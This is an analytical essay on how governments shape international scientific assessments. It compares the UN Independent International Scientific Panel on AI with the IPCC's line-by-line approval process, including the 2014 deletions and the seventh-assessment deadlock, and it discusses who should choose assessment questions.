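The Assembly voted on all 40 candidates as a single list, so a government with doubts about one had to accept that candidate or withhold support from the whole list. This protects individual scientists from governments that dislike them, but it also weakens the check on unsuitable candidates. The realistic time to remove a name is when the Secretary-General selects the candidates.

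The vote also showed that a majority can appoint experts over the objections of a leading AI power. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer, a retired University of Colorado professor, joined the panel although their government had voted against it. They could join because members serve in a personal capacity.

### What governments asked for at the first hearing

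On 19 June 2026, twelve days before the preliminary report came out, Bengio and Ressa appeared before the Assembly for the first of the hearings the resolution provides for. Delegates commented on scope as well as progress.

India asked for strict adherence to the mandate and wanted the panel to give equal attention to how developing countries can benefit from AI. Russia insisted that the work stay purely non-military and put the interests of the "global majority" first. The European Union proposed nine subjects for thematic briefs, including education, labour markets, cybersecurity, the environment and AI's effects on children.

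Ressa replied with the panel's own ideas for briefs, which included governance instruments, space, quantum technology, courts and financial markets, as well as two subjects on the EU's list, the environment and child safety. She presented these as subjects the panel had already discussed, so the overlap is not evidence that the EU's request had an effect.

Several governments wanted recommendations as well as an assessment. Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries' bloc, asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", and China hoped the report's recommendations would be practical. India belongs to the same bloc as Uruguay but warned the panel against prescribing policy. Bengio answered that the panel makes no recommendations, because making them would very quickly politicise its work and make it difficult to stick to the evidence.

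The hearing worked as a public consultation in which governments could press for subjects and the co-chairs could decline them. It came too late for governments' views to have much effect on the preliminary report. Bengio spoke of the members as having already given the text their final approval. If governments want a say in the 2027 report, they will need a hearing much earlier in the drafting. That would make their advice more useful, but it might also make it harder for the experts to ignore.

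### What the panel decided for itself

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) states in its preliminary report that it exercised "full discretion over the inclusion of the content" and that the report does not represent the views of the United Nations or of any government. Each member, as a UN "expert on mission", has promised not to seek or accept instructions from a government or any other source.

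Bengio's description to the Assembly partly supports the claim that the panel had discretion. The members chose seven themes, ranging from the science of AI to human rights and child safety, and formed a working group for each. Every member could read any group's drafts and attend its meetings. Volunteers ran the groups but had no more say than other members. After a three-day meeting in Madrid in April, a smaller group with at least one volunteer from each theme made urgent editorial decisions, and any member could join its weekly meetings. According to UN Transcripts, Bengio mentioned no stage at which governments or UN officials could change the text.

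Under the members' published rule, the report represents "a broad consensus among its members", and no member has to endorse every point. Bengio said that at the end of the process each member received the whole text and could approve it or refuse, and that nobody refused. A member who refused could have had the disagreement recorded at the end of the report, but could not have blocked publication.

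The procedure gives the panel's authors the right to have their dissent printed, which the International AI Safety Report does not give its writers. It also prevents governments from exercising a veto through any member. An expert who came under pressure at home could only register an objection.

The 40 members may have disagreed on some points even though none formally dissented. Bengio said that seeking consensus sometimes meant writing about the points on which "a sufficient majority" agreed. The panel could drop contested points during drafting, before any member had a reason to refuse the final text. Ressa told delegates that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, and that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

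She also said that the members had found it remarkably easy to agree across national lines. If so, the experts' own caution moderated the report more than their governments' rivalries did. But she is a co-chair judging her own panel, and outsiders have no drafts to check her claim against.

Section 4.2 of the report, on the scope of the mandate, is a single paragraph about military AI. The panel quotes the Assembly's exclusion to explain why it left out military applications and lethal autonomous weapons. It reads the exclusion as also covering the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies, where this concerns the military domain. Their misuse by non-state groups remains in scope, and the panel lists it among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions.

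The boundary therefore depends on who uses an AI system and for what purpose. A terrorist cell or an army laboratory might use the same AI model to help design a pathogen, and much of the technical evidence about the model would be the same in either case. The panel can describe the model's capability and the danger from terrorists, but it has to leave out the danger from military use. Its report may therefore give readers an incomplete picture of the risk, even if every sentence is accurate.

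Military AI is the only forbidden subject mentioned in Section 4.2. The other gaps in the report result from the panel's own choices, thin evidence or lack of time. The panel says it did not try to cover every opportunity and risk, and concentrated on some of the most pressing.

In the next section of the report, on future work, the panel offers governments more influence than it has to. It promises to take the outcomes of the Global Dialogue into account and "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". Resolution 79/325 does not give member states the power to set tasks. In early 2025, the negotiators had considered a weaker power, letting the Dialogue suggest subjects, but it did not reach the final text.

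The sentence may be only a courtesy to the body that appointed the panel, but it could still weaken the panel's position. If governments take up the offer, the experts will have to decide whether a task comes from the whole Assembly, a group of countries or one persistent delegation, and they have published no procedure for refusing. A safer approach would be to invite suggestions, publish them and explain why the panel accepted or rejected each one.

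### The dispute over procedures and the secretariat

A week after the panel published its preliminary report, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the panel had not yet shown how it was independent. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that readers must take the panel's independence on trust, though they do not accuse it of being under anyone's control. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating such a panel, so the criticism does not come from opponents of the idea.

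The Umeå researchers ask whether governments filter the panel's reports as they do the IPCC's summaries, and whether the panel sets its own agenda. The available evidence suggests that the panel is independent on both points. The resolution contains no approval step, and the United Nations states that the panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". The UN published this statement before the preliminary report, so it was not responding to the researchers. Bengio told the Assembly in June that the members chose the themes themselves, although how they ranked them remains unclear.

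The criticism is stronger on decision rules. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish how it assesses evidence, what counts as consensus and what happens to minority positions. Bengio's account partly answers the last point, but he gave it orally, and the report does not describe the sign-off procedure. The threshold for a "sufficient majority" of the 40 members is still undefined. It could mean 21 members or 35, and a finding that 19 experts reject should carry a different weight from one that five reject.

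The researchers also object that the report presents a consensus that smooths over disagreements, even though the panel describes documenting them as part of its mandate. The resolution doesn't include this task, so the panel arguably falls short of a standard it set for itself. Its list of evidence gaps does show where the science is uncertain, for instance on whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies, but uncertainty that all the members acknowledge is different from disagreement among them. When experts interpret the same evidence differently, policymakers would benefit from seeing each interpretation and the reasons for it.

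The researchers' proposed remedies include meeting summaries and records of deliberation, but Ressa told the Assembly that confidentiality and strict limits on access to meetings and documents protect the panel from interference. A member from a country with an intolerant government would probably speak less freely if officials at home could read the minutes. The panel could avoid most of this problem by publishing its rules, the competing arguments and the number of members behind each position, without naming the members.

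The secretariat is the most difficult part of the dispute. Tucker and colleagues call for a clear separation between the panel's scientific work and its staff, because the secretariat sits in the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy mandate. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, many governments had shared this worry and preferred to draw on a wider group of UN agencies rather than entrust the secretariat to that office. The resolution asked for support from across the UN system and named no lead office, but the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies now coordinates the work, with staff from other agencies.

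The panel's report lists three people from the United Nations University who helped with editing and drafting. They report to the panel on content and language, and to their university on administrative matters. They also have to meet the secretariat's deadlines and share what they produce with it. The panel's experts therefore have authority over the wording, but UN officials can see the text as it develops.

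The report also names nine "rapporteurs" from UN bodies, including three from UNESCO, two from the International Telecommunication Union and two from the UN human rights office. The note on reporting lines covers only the drafting staff, and the report does not explain what the rapporteurs did. If they summarised discussions for the working groups, they had some influence over the draft, like the staff who collate comments on the International AI Safety Report. Several of these agencies run AI programmes, and the report discusses the kind of governance work they do. It calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. The panel's experts may have reached that view independently, but readers would find that easier to believe if they knew who wrote the first draft.

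The UN's description of the secretariat allows for such involvement. Its staff provide logistical, administrative and "other substantive support as requested by the Panel", but do not direct the scientific work. According to Oweke, governments had wanted the UN to stay out of the substance altogether. But forty experts working part-time to a four-month deadline had good reason to ask for such support.

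It is unclear whether the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has adopted formal rules since July. On the page for its *Preliminary Report*, the panel announces further consultations and thematic briefs, but it does not appear to have published rules of procedure, members' disclosures or a first brief by early October 2026. It can publish its consensus threshold, sign-off procedure and rapporteurs' tasks without governments' permission, because the resolution left all three to the panel.

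## What happens when governments approve the text?

Governments cannot approve or reject the text of either AI assessment, but they have that power over the IPCC's climate reports. Most of the changes they obtain there make the summaries longer and add explanations and examples. However, some governments have removed findings that the authors considered sound on a few subjects that matter in climate negotiations. Since 2024, the larger dispute has been over when to publish the next reports, and governments have not set a date.

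### The IPCC process, in order

The IPCC assesses climate research every five to seven years. Three working groups write separate reports on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on mitigation (ways of cutting emissions). Under the IPCC's procedures (IPCC, 2013), governments take part at the first step.

Experts at a scoping meeting draft the outline of each IPCC report. Governments, observer organisations and the IPCC's bureau nominate the experts, and the bureau, whose members the governments elect, chooses who attends. The plenary of member governments then decides whether to prepare the report and agrees on its scope, outline, schedule and budget. Because the plenary works by consensus, a single government can hold up the outline. For the synthesis report, which combines the three parts, the plenary also approves the questions that the authors address.

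Governments and observer organisations also propose authors. The bureau selects the authors and can add experts whom nobody proposed but whose publications it knows.

Other experts review the IPCC authors' first draft for at least six weeks, while governments receive it for information only. Experts and governments then review a second draft at the same time, for at least eight weeks, and each government sends back one combined set of comments. After the report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.

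The working group's co-chairs, who are scientists, prepare the summary for policymakers. Governments comment on it in writing, and the authors revise it. Delegates and authors then meet to go through it line by line, and every government present has to agree to every sentence.

Governments accept the chapters behind the summary but don't approve them. According to an IPCC factsheet (2024), acceptance means that governments consider the chapters comprehensive, objective and balanced, but have not discussed them line by line. The lead authors remain responsible for the content, and the cover must state that governments did not approve the report in detail.

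The one weak point in this separation is that authors may still have to change the chapters after governments accept them, to match the approved summary. The authors must list these changes in writing, so anyone can see where the summary affected the science behind it.

### What authors can refuse

The authors' main protection is the rule that the summary must be consistent with the chapters. If a delegate wants a sentence that the evidence doesn't support, the authors can refuse it. The co-chairs or the IPCC chair, not the delegates, introduce any new wording, according to Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*.

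However, the authors cannot make governments keep a sentence. In the Associated Press' *UN climate report balances science and politics* (2014), Chris Field, who co-chaired the working group on impacts, said that scientists have a two-way valve and can move findings into or out of the summary, while governments have a one-way valve and can only take findings out. The main risk of approval is therefore that the summary will omit findings.

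Authors can prepare for objections they expect. In September 2013 the carbon budget, which links total carbon dioxide emissions to a given level of warming, was among the most disputed topics in the physical science summary. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the reference to cumulative emissions, according to *Changing climate change*, a history of the concept at the IPCC. The chapter's authors had learned of the opposition from review comments and rumours, and had taken particular care to support each sentence. The finding stayed in the summary, although it was reportedly the last part that governments approved.

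Authors who know which governments will object may also write differently from the first draft onwards, which a comparison of later drafts won't reveal.

### What approval changes

In the most thorough measurement, Mach and colleagues compared the drafts that governments received for comment with the final texts of eight summaries, four from the assessment completed in 2007 and four from the one completed in 2014. All eight grew, by 17 to 53 percent. The later four went from about 8,300 words to 10,500 on average.

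For the 2014 summary on impacts, they also catalogued all 886 revisions and their purposes. The summary's authors made 598 before the approval session, while answering governments' written comments, and the other 288 came during the session. The earlier revisions mostly concerned clarity, scientific rigour and explanation. Policy relevance accounted for 6 percent of the purposes before the session and 15 percent during it, when delegates also obtained more examples and more changes of emphasis and balance.

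Two-thirds of the revisions to this summary came from written comments, which a body can invite without giving governments a veto. But the authors may have taken those comments more seriously because the text would later need the same governments' approval.

The study has limits. Field, who co-wrote it, had co-chaired the working group that produced this summary, and he called the approval process "a little jewel" in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*. The researchers used their own knowledge of the session to decide why each change was made, and a delegate or author who lost an argument there might have classified some changes differently. Counting words or the purposes of changes also cannot show whether a finding became weaker.

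Mach and colleagues found that in most of the eight summaries, governments and authors deleted few words relative to the number they added. The exceptions were the 2007 summary on impacts, with nearly one word deleted for every two added, and the 2014 summary on mitigation, with one for every three. Both approval sessions were unusually tense. Mach and colleagues acknowledge that the causation may run either way, since heavy rewriting before a session could have made it tense.

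They also measured passages on politically sensitive subjects in the 2013 and 2014 summaries.

| Passage | Words in the draft sent to governments | Words in the final summary |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rise in temperature | 132 | 217 |
| Apparent slowdown in warming (the "hiatus") | 54 | 128 |
| Cumulative emissions | 145 | 275 |
| Global economic impacts | 113 | 259 |
| Dangerous climate change, in the impacts summary | 445 | 593 |
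| Dangerous climate change, in the synthesis report | 156 | 0 |
| International cooperation on mitigation | 677 | 233 |

Politically sensitive passages usually grew, because delegates asked for context and qualifications. When governments could not agree on a passage, they shortened or removed it. The two passages on dangerous climate change address the same article of the UN climate convention, yet one grew by a third and governments dropped the other, so the subject alone can't explain the difference. Mach and colleagues think the way the chair or co-chairs run a session also matters.

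### The 2014 deletion

The best-known removal came in Berlin in April 2014, when delegates met to approve the mitigation summary. Representatives of 107 countries attended, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014). The draft included text and figures showing greenhouse gas emissions by region and by countries' income group. Rich countries had contributed most since the industrial revolution, but in the most recent decade their emissions had begun to level off while those of upper-middle-income countries rose rapidly.

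Several governments objected, including Brazil, China, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia, according to an interview with David Victor, a lead author, in *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies* (Howard, 2014). Negotiations for what became the Paris Agreement were under way, and classifying countries by income could have affected which of them had to cut emissions. Developing countries feared that the graphs would help the industrialised countries they held historically responsible, according to press reports cited by Gupta in *IPCC author slams report, especially summary*. Rich countries also had reason to be uncomfortable, because the same data showed their past emissions.

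In Climate Home News' *Saudis accused of deleting part of UN climate science report*, John Broome, another of the report's authors, described how the argument ended. Other countries strongly opposed the deletion but couldn't prevent it under the consensus rule. By 4:15 in the morning no compromises were left, and a tired plenary approved the section without the income groups. The summary lost three figures and ten panels of figures. When talks run that late, a consensus rule favours delegations that are willing to wait.

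The deleted material stayed in the full report and its technical summary. In July 2014 the journal Science published three articles by some of the report's authors, who disagreed about what had gone wrong.

Victor and two colleagues argued that a small number of countries could block findings that many scientists had agreed on after years of review. Victor told Howard that he would ideally like a firmer separation between diplomats and scientists, but couldn't imagine governments accepting one. He suggested that the public should look more to national assessments on contentious subjects.

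Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha (2014) replied in *Political implications of data presentation* that complaints about government overreach rest on a misleadingly simple view of the process. They wanted to keep approval because it gives governments a share in the summary that they don't have in an ordinary technical report. They proposed that scientists and officials talk more, and earlier.

Ottmar Edenhofer, a co-chair of the working group, and Jan Minx, who headed its support staff, took a third position, comparing scientists to mapmakers who set out the possible routes and policymakers to navigators who choose one. According to the Potsdam Institute's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), Edenhofer denied that the document had become a summary written by policymakers, although he would have liked wider agreement, particularly on how well past climate policies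 had worked. He thought the main difficulty was that facts and values are entangled in such subjects, and that new procedures would not remove it.

Dubash and colleagues have a point about presentation. Grouping countries by income is a choice, and Pidcock (2014) notes in *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics* that income is not the only cause of differences in emissions. Another grouping might have caused less trouble. But Victor had a strong answer to the idea that earlier talks would have helped. He said that almost none of the 38,000 comments reviewers sent during the report's development hinted at the fight to come. Governments that plan to use a veto at the end have little reason to reveal their objections early.

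Governments made a separate cut at the same session, to the passage on international cooperation (final table row above). *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (Stavins, 2014) reproduces a letter of complaint that Robert Stavins, one of the report's coordinating lead authors, sent to the co-chairs. He wrote that after two hours of talks in a small group, governments would approve only what remained after removing anything that made any of them uncomfortable. He put the loss at almost 75 percent, somewhat more than the 66 percent Mach and colleagues later measured between drafts. Stavins later complained, in Resources' *Understanding the IPCC*, that parts of the press had read his criticism of one section as an attack on the whole IPCC.

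These cuts made the summary less complete but not false. Within three months, the journal Science had printed a removed chart and news outlets had reported which governments objected, but an official who read only the summary would still have missed what was cut.

### How much of the caution comes from scientists

Field thought the one-way valve helped explain why IPCC findings always sound so measured. Pouget and colleagues mention accusations that the IPCC has made overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise. But governments may not be the main cause.

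Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argue that climate scientists themselves lean towards cautious estimates, a tendency they call "erring on the side of least drama". Their examples include predictions of Arctic ozone depletion and of the possible disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet. They suggest that this is partly because scientists value restraint, scepticism and moderation, so an alarming prediction can look like a breach of scientific norms even when the evidence supports it.

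A handful of cases can't establish how common this tendency is, but because it exists, a cautious summary is not by itself evidence of political pressure. The New Republic noted that the 63-page summary of the IPCC's 2022 mitigation report contains little direct language on phasing out coal, oil and gas, although the full report of nearly 3,000 pages gives a stark picture of their continued use. Government representatives had edited that summary in the longest approval session in IPCC history. Only a comparison with the authors' draft would show whether the governments removed such language or the authors had left it out themselves.

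The UN Scientific Panel's first report was also cautious, even though no government could edit it, so removing government approval from an assessment would not necessarily remove its caution.

### The seventh assessment

The outline and timetable of the IPCC's seventh assessment have caused more trouble than the wording of any summary. Scientists drafted outlines at a scoping meeting in Kuala Lumpur in December 2024. Two months later, governments considered them at a meeting in Hangzhou, China, which the United States did not attend.

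The governments agreed on the outlines, with changes. Diána Ürge-Vorsatz, a vice-chair of the IPCC, wrote that delegates had challenged, replaced or deleted terms such as "Paris Agreement", "fossil fuels" and "NDCs" (countries' national climate pledges) in the working documents, according to Portfolio's *Óriási károkat okozhat Trump lépése a globális klímaügynek* (2025).

This is one participant's account. Authors can still write about coal if the outline omits the words "fossil fuels", and a report on cutting emissions could hardly avoid it. But the outline affects how much coverage a subject gets, because the report has to conform to the plan that governments approved. A subject without its own heading may get a paragraph instead of the specialist authors and several pages that it will get with one.

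The dispute over timing began in January 2024, when governments meeting in Istanbul agreed that the synthesis report would appear by late 2029 but left the dates of the three working group reports open (Hindustan Times, *IPCC to deliver ‘synthesis’ report only by end of 2029*). European and Latin American states, small islands and the least developed countries want all three reports in time for the second Global Stocktake, the review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement that governments will carry out in 2028. Saudi Arabia, India, China and Russia are among those that want more time.

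By February 2025 governments had postponed the decision three times. They failed to reach one again later that year and, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), settled for a measure that let work continue in 2026. The sixth and most recent attempt was in Addis Ababa from 12 to 16 October 2026. The chair, Jim Skea, suspended the session without agreement on the dates or the IPCC's budget, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026). Reuters' *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) calls the deadlock unprecedented in the IPCC's history.

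Both sides say they are defending the science. The countries that want later dates argue that a rushed schedule would overburden reviewers and shut out researchers from poorer countries, who may struggle to publish in time or to get leave for unpaid IPCC work. Joyce Kimutai, who represents Kenya, told Reuters that a very quick process would not be inclusive. AFP's *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026) reports that ministers from 35 mostly European and small-island countries blamed "those whose entrenched interests are at odds with reducing greenhouse gases".

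The concern about inclusion is real but explains only part of the deadlock. The least developed countries, which have some of the smallest research budgets, as a group want the reports before the stocktake. Zambia proposed meeting the 2028 date and protecting developing countries in other ways, such as by keeping review periods from overlapping. Several of the governments asking for 2029 depend heavily on fossil fuels and would face less pressure if the stocktake went ahead without new findings on mitigation. It is impossible to say how much each motive influences a particular government.

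Delaying a report can have the same effect as deleting a finding. A journal could print the chart that was removed in Berlin, but a delay leaves no removed material to print, and the governments that ask for it can say they are concerned about quality.

### Approval at other bodies

IPBES is structured like the IPCC but treats governments' final written comments differently. Its plenary approves the summary line by line and accepts the chapters. Governments may submit written comments between eight and two weeks before the plenary, but under the IPBES guide these only help the experts prepare. The draft is not revised in response, so governments must raise any changes they still want at the meeting. Pouget and colleagues nevertheless describe approval at IPBES as typically less detailed than at the IPCC. IPBES assessments take about three years, roughly half as long as an IPCC cycle.

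The table sets both bodies beside UNSCEAR, the UN's radiation committee.

| Stage | IPCC | IPBES | UNSCEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and scope | Governments agree on the outline by consensus | Governments take part in scoping and decide whether to start | Governments commission reports |
| Drafts | Governments comment | Governments comment | Governments comment and supply data |
| Summary | Governments approve it line by line | Governments approve it line by line | Governments have no power of approval |
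| Full report | Governments accept it | Governments accept it | Governments have no power of approval |

The UN General Assembly passes resolutions acknowledging UNSCEAR's reports, which gives them official standing after the scientists have finished. Pouget and colleagues doubted that this would work for AI, because radiation science is relatively stable, the committee avoids safety standards and the technology's economic benefits, and only 31 countries sit on it. They recommended that the UN build something more like the IPCC, with governments and scientists producing the report together, but the panel the UN created is much more like UNSCEAR.

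Approval can also fail altogether. In 2025 governments could not agree on a summary for policymakers for the seventh Global Environment Outlook, the UN Environment Programme's main assessment of the state of the environment. The programme published the full report that December without a summary that governments had jointly accepted.

### What carries over to AI

Line-by-line approval would suit AI assessments badly, most obviously because it is slow. The IPCC's two main review rounds together take at least fourteen weeks, before delegates see the final summary. The UN Scientific Panel had less than four months to produce its whole preliminary report. An annual assessment that followed the IPCC's timetable would spend much of the year under review.

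Approval would also weaken AI authors more than climate authors. The carbon budget survived in 2013 because its authors could point to published research. Published research on AI is thinner, and companies hold much of the best evidence. The IPCC admits unpublished material only if reviewers can see it. Under the same rule, a company would have to show its confidential test results to reviewers from many governments, or the authors would have to do without them. Neither option would much help an author defend a sentence about a dangerous capability. Pouget and colleagues add that political dilution is a particular risk where uncertainty is high, for example when authors assign likelihoods to future scenarios, and AI assessments depend heavily on such judgements.

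Security concerns make governments' power to remove findings more dangerous. The governments that objected in Berlin were protecting their position in a negotiation. A government reading a draft on AI may be protecting its own cyber operations or its leading companies, and under a consensus rule it could remove a finding that threatened them from the summary. The General Assembly could avoid this veto by voting on the text, as it voted on the panel's members. But if the United States or China voted against a summary, governments would lose the shared ownership that is the main reason for approval.

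Several IPCC practices would transfer well to AI assessments because they don't depend on a veto. After releasing a report, the assessments could publish its drafts, government comments and authors' replies, except for confidential evidence. Readers could then check whether a government's comments had weakened a finding. The assessments could also invite detailed written comments from governments, since such comments produced most of the revisions that Mach and colleagues catalogued.

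The IPCC doesn't require line-by-line approval for everything it publishes. Its technical papers go through a faster process without approval. Experts and governments review a draft together for at least four weeks, and governments then get a final review of at least four more. The authors finish the text in consultation with the bureau, and a footnote can record views that the paper does not adequately reflect. These papers may draw only on material already in IPCC reports, so the format would need some adjustment to include new findings about AI. Otherwise the process closely resembles the one Bengio's team adopted in 2024.

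The seventh assessment also shows the value of a fixed deadline. The UN panel's annual deadline cut short its first report, but it also stops a government that dislikes a coming report from postponing it simply by withholding consent.

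## Who should choose the questions?

Governments have good reasons to influence the questions in an AI assessment, since they pay for it and have to act on the answers. However, if they can delete questions, they can prevent unwelcome findings. Leaving the list entirely to experts is also a problem, because experts have their own interests and favourite subjects. The more promising arrangements make it easy for governments to add a question and difficult, or at least embarrassing, to remove one.

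### The reasoning behind the 2024 proposal

Pouget and colleagues drew on an expert workshop that the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative held in July 2024. They concluded that no single process could be fast, rigorous, comprehensive and acceptable to every government. They therefore wanted the academics' report on advanced AI to be separate from any UN report.

One reason was that the report was to appear at least once a year, and they expected a process built around member states to be too slow for such a fast-changing field.

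Pouget and colleagues also wanted technical depth. Much of the important research on advanced AI has not been peer reviewed, so the report's writers have to judge for themselves which sources to trust. Pouget and colleagues thought this might require a sizable group of highly competent scientists who could act independently. Independence would also help the writers deal with companies and other groups that hold useful evidence.

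Finally, academics would be freer to write about uncertain futures. A forecast of what AI systems will do in three years depends on judgement, and published measurements can't settle it. If delegates helped draft the report, a government that disliked a forecast could press for a milder one, and the authors would have little data to defend the original.

The proposal mentions scope endorsement only as an example of how governments might still contribute. It doesn't specify who would draft the list of questions, how many governments would have to accept it, or what would happen if they refused.

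These gaps matter because the three reasons are stronger arguments against government control of wording than for government endorsement of scope. Endorsing the scope takes less time than reviewing every draft, since it happens once, at the start. It also draws on governments' knowledge of their upcoming decisions, which academics know less about. But it does little to protect the freedom to discuss uncertain futures, because a government that could not dispute a forecast of AI systems escaping human control could instead refuse to endorse the question.

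Pouget and colleagues recognised that any choice of scope had drawbacks. A narrow report on advanced AI could frustrate countries that worry more about missing the technology's benefits, including many low-income countries as well as China and France. A wider report might win those countries over, but it would take longer and give governments more to disagree about. The United Kingdom and the United States might also complain that it diluted the discussion of risk.

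### How an accurate report can mislead

In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes an experiment from 2025 with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students who used an ordinary AI chatbot did 48 percent better during mathematics practice than students without AI, and those who used a tutoring system that gave guided hints did 127 percent better. When the researchers later tested what the students had learned, those who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed.

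Suppose an assessment had asked only whether AI improves students' practice results. It could have reported the 48 percent figure correctly, with the right citation and a suitable statement of confidence, and an education ministry might have bought the chatbot. Reviewers who checked the report sentence by sentence would not have found the error, because the error was the failure to ask what students learn.

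There are far too many questions for one assessment to cover, so someone has to leave some out. A database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lists about 1,600 risks from AI, according to The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argues in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) that science alone cannot tell us which truths are worth finding. Endless truths are of no use to anyone, and which ones are significant depends partly on people's practical interests and curiosity. On this view, a scientist who ranks AI-enabled fraud above AI's water consumption is making a judgement about what matters, even with excellent data on both.

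Definitions can also limit scope, and readers may not notice. The UN panel describes AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that this leaves out the people who design and train them. He traces a gradual shift in official definitions since 2019, and thinks it will obscure human accountability in policies based on those definitions. Salvaggio acknowledges that the panel still considered designers, since it found that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm. But a government that adopted the definition without the finding could easily overlook the companies' role in causing harm.

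Heather Douglas, another philosopher of science, argues in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009) that values may play a direct role in deciding what to study, meaning that they count as reasons for the choice. They may not play that role when scientists decide what the evidence shows, because wanting a claim to be true is no reason to believe it. Values may still play an indirect role there, by helping scientists decide how much evidence is enough, given the harm that a mistake would do.

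Douglas adds that nobody should choose a question and a method that together fix the answer in advance. A government that cares about employment may therefore ask for a chapter on jobs, but it should not insist that the chapter cover only the jobs AI creates.

### Why governments should have a say

The simplest argument for government input is accountability, since nobody elected the experts whose choice of questions affects what dozens of governments pay attention to. Kitcher's ideal is a research agenda that representatives of different perspectives in society would choose together after learning from experts and one another. He rejects a vote on people's existing preferences because voters may not know what research could offer. Governments are imperfect stand-ins for his representatives, because some are unelected and elected ones also speak for their industries. But most of the world's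 people have no other way to influence an international assessment.

Governments also know what they need to decide. If several are drafting laws on AI companions for children, a chapter on that subject will be more useful this year than after the laws have passed. Experts can learn about such plans only if officials tell them.

National priorities differ too. As The Global Observatory points out, a country where few people use AI faces less risk from it, and countries vary in how much risk they will accept for innovation. A list of questions drawn up in Montreal or London may not suit a country that fears being left behind, or one that already uses AI in its hospitals.

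Gaps in the research strengthen this argument. The UN panel found that economic evidence on AI comes mainly from the United States and Europe, from uses in English and from digital tasks that are easy to measure. It warned that policies based on this evidence may not suit the places where two-thirds of the world's workers live. Experts who choose questions based on existing research will repeat the imbalance. An official from a country with millions of informal workers may be the only person in the process who asks about them. The answer might be that nobody knows, but reporting that could show research funders the gap.

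### Why they should not be able to delete questions

Removing a question is safer for a government than disputing a finding. Its delegate can say that the subject is premature, belongs to another body or would make the report too long, and doesn't have to argue about the evidence with scientists who have read it. Each of these objections is sometimes true, so outsiders can't easily tell when one is a pretext.

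Governments can also delay an assessment while they discuss its scope. The authors cannot sensibly recruit specialists for a chapter that may be dropped, so a two-month delay in agreeing the list of questions can leave an annual report with two months less for writing.

Bargaining can distort the list even when every government behaves reasonably. Two governments that each dislike one question may agree to drop both. Or each may insist on its own favourite, so the list grows until no subject gets proper treatment. In June 2026, the European Union alone suggested nine subjects for short reports by the UN panel. An assessment with forty part-time authors could cover only a few of those well.

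Experts who expect governments to refuse a question may also leave it off the first draft of the list. This would be a sensible way to save time, and it would leave no record of government influence.

Roger Pielke's *The Honest Broker* (2007) helps explain what an assessment loses when it can answer only approved questions. Pielke describes four idealised roles for scientists who deal with policy. The pure scientist supplies findings without considering their use, and the science arbiter answers decision makers' factual questions. The issue advocate argues for a particular course of action, while the honest broker sets out the range of possible choices and may widen it.

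Experts who answer only the questions that governments have endorsed are science arbiters. Pielke thinks that role works when people broadly agree on goals and the science is fairly certain, as when a town wants to know whether a tornado is coming. On AI, governments disagree about goals and much of the science is unsettled. An honest broker would sometimes have to raise a possibility that no government had asked about, and a power to delete questions could prevent that.

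No AI assessment has yet given governments this power, so the evidence that they would misuse it comes mainly from disputes over outlines at the IPCC. Governments may not misuse it on every AI subject. Many might welcome a frank chapter on AI-enabled fraud, for instance, because none of them gains from fraud.

### Experts have agendas too

Excluding governments does not make the choice of questions neutral. Pielke calls it "stealth issue advocacy" when scientists pursue a political aim while claiming only to report the science. An expert who wants strict regulation could do this by selecting the questions with the most alarming answers. More often, the bias is probably less deliberate, and experts favor the subject they have spent twenty years on because they consider it the most important.

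Tucker and colleagues raise this concern about the UN panel. They find it unclear why its preliminary report gives prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk but covers the inequalities and widely spread harms of existing systems much more thinly. The emphasis mirrors the research agendas of some of the panel's best-known members. Tucker and colleagues object that the panel has not explained how it selected and ranked its topics, so readers can't tell whether a subject is prominent because it matters most or because of who sits on the panel. They do not doubt the members' integrity.

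The complaint about the missing explanation is more convincing than the one about balance. Of the report's eight headline findings, four concern the concentration of AI development in a few hands, AI's uneven benefits, countries' unequal capacity to influence AI, and the conditions they need to use it. Another covers human rights. Only two are mainly about advancing capabilities and AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little supervision. Headings are a crude measure of balance, though, and the executive summary warns that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

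The panel's members also seem to disagree about how to discuss such outcomes. At an event in New York on 21 September 2026, Joëlle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Bengio wanted to separate what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, and said that experts still disagree about the extrapolations. Barral's employer has a commercial interest in the public staying calm about AI, but the exchange still makes it less likely that one school of thought dictated the panel's topics.

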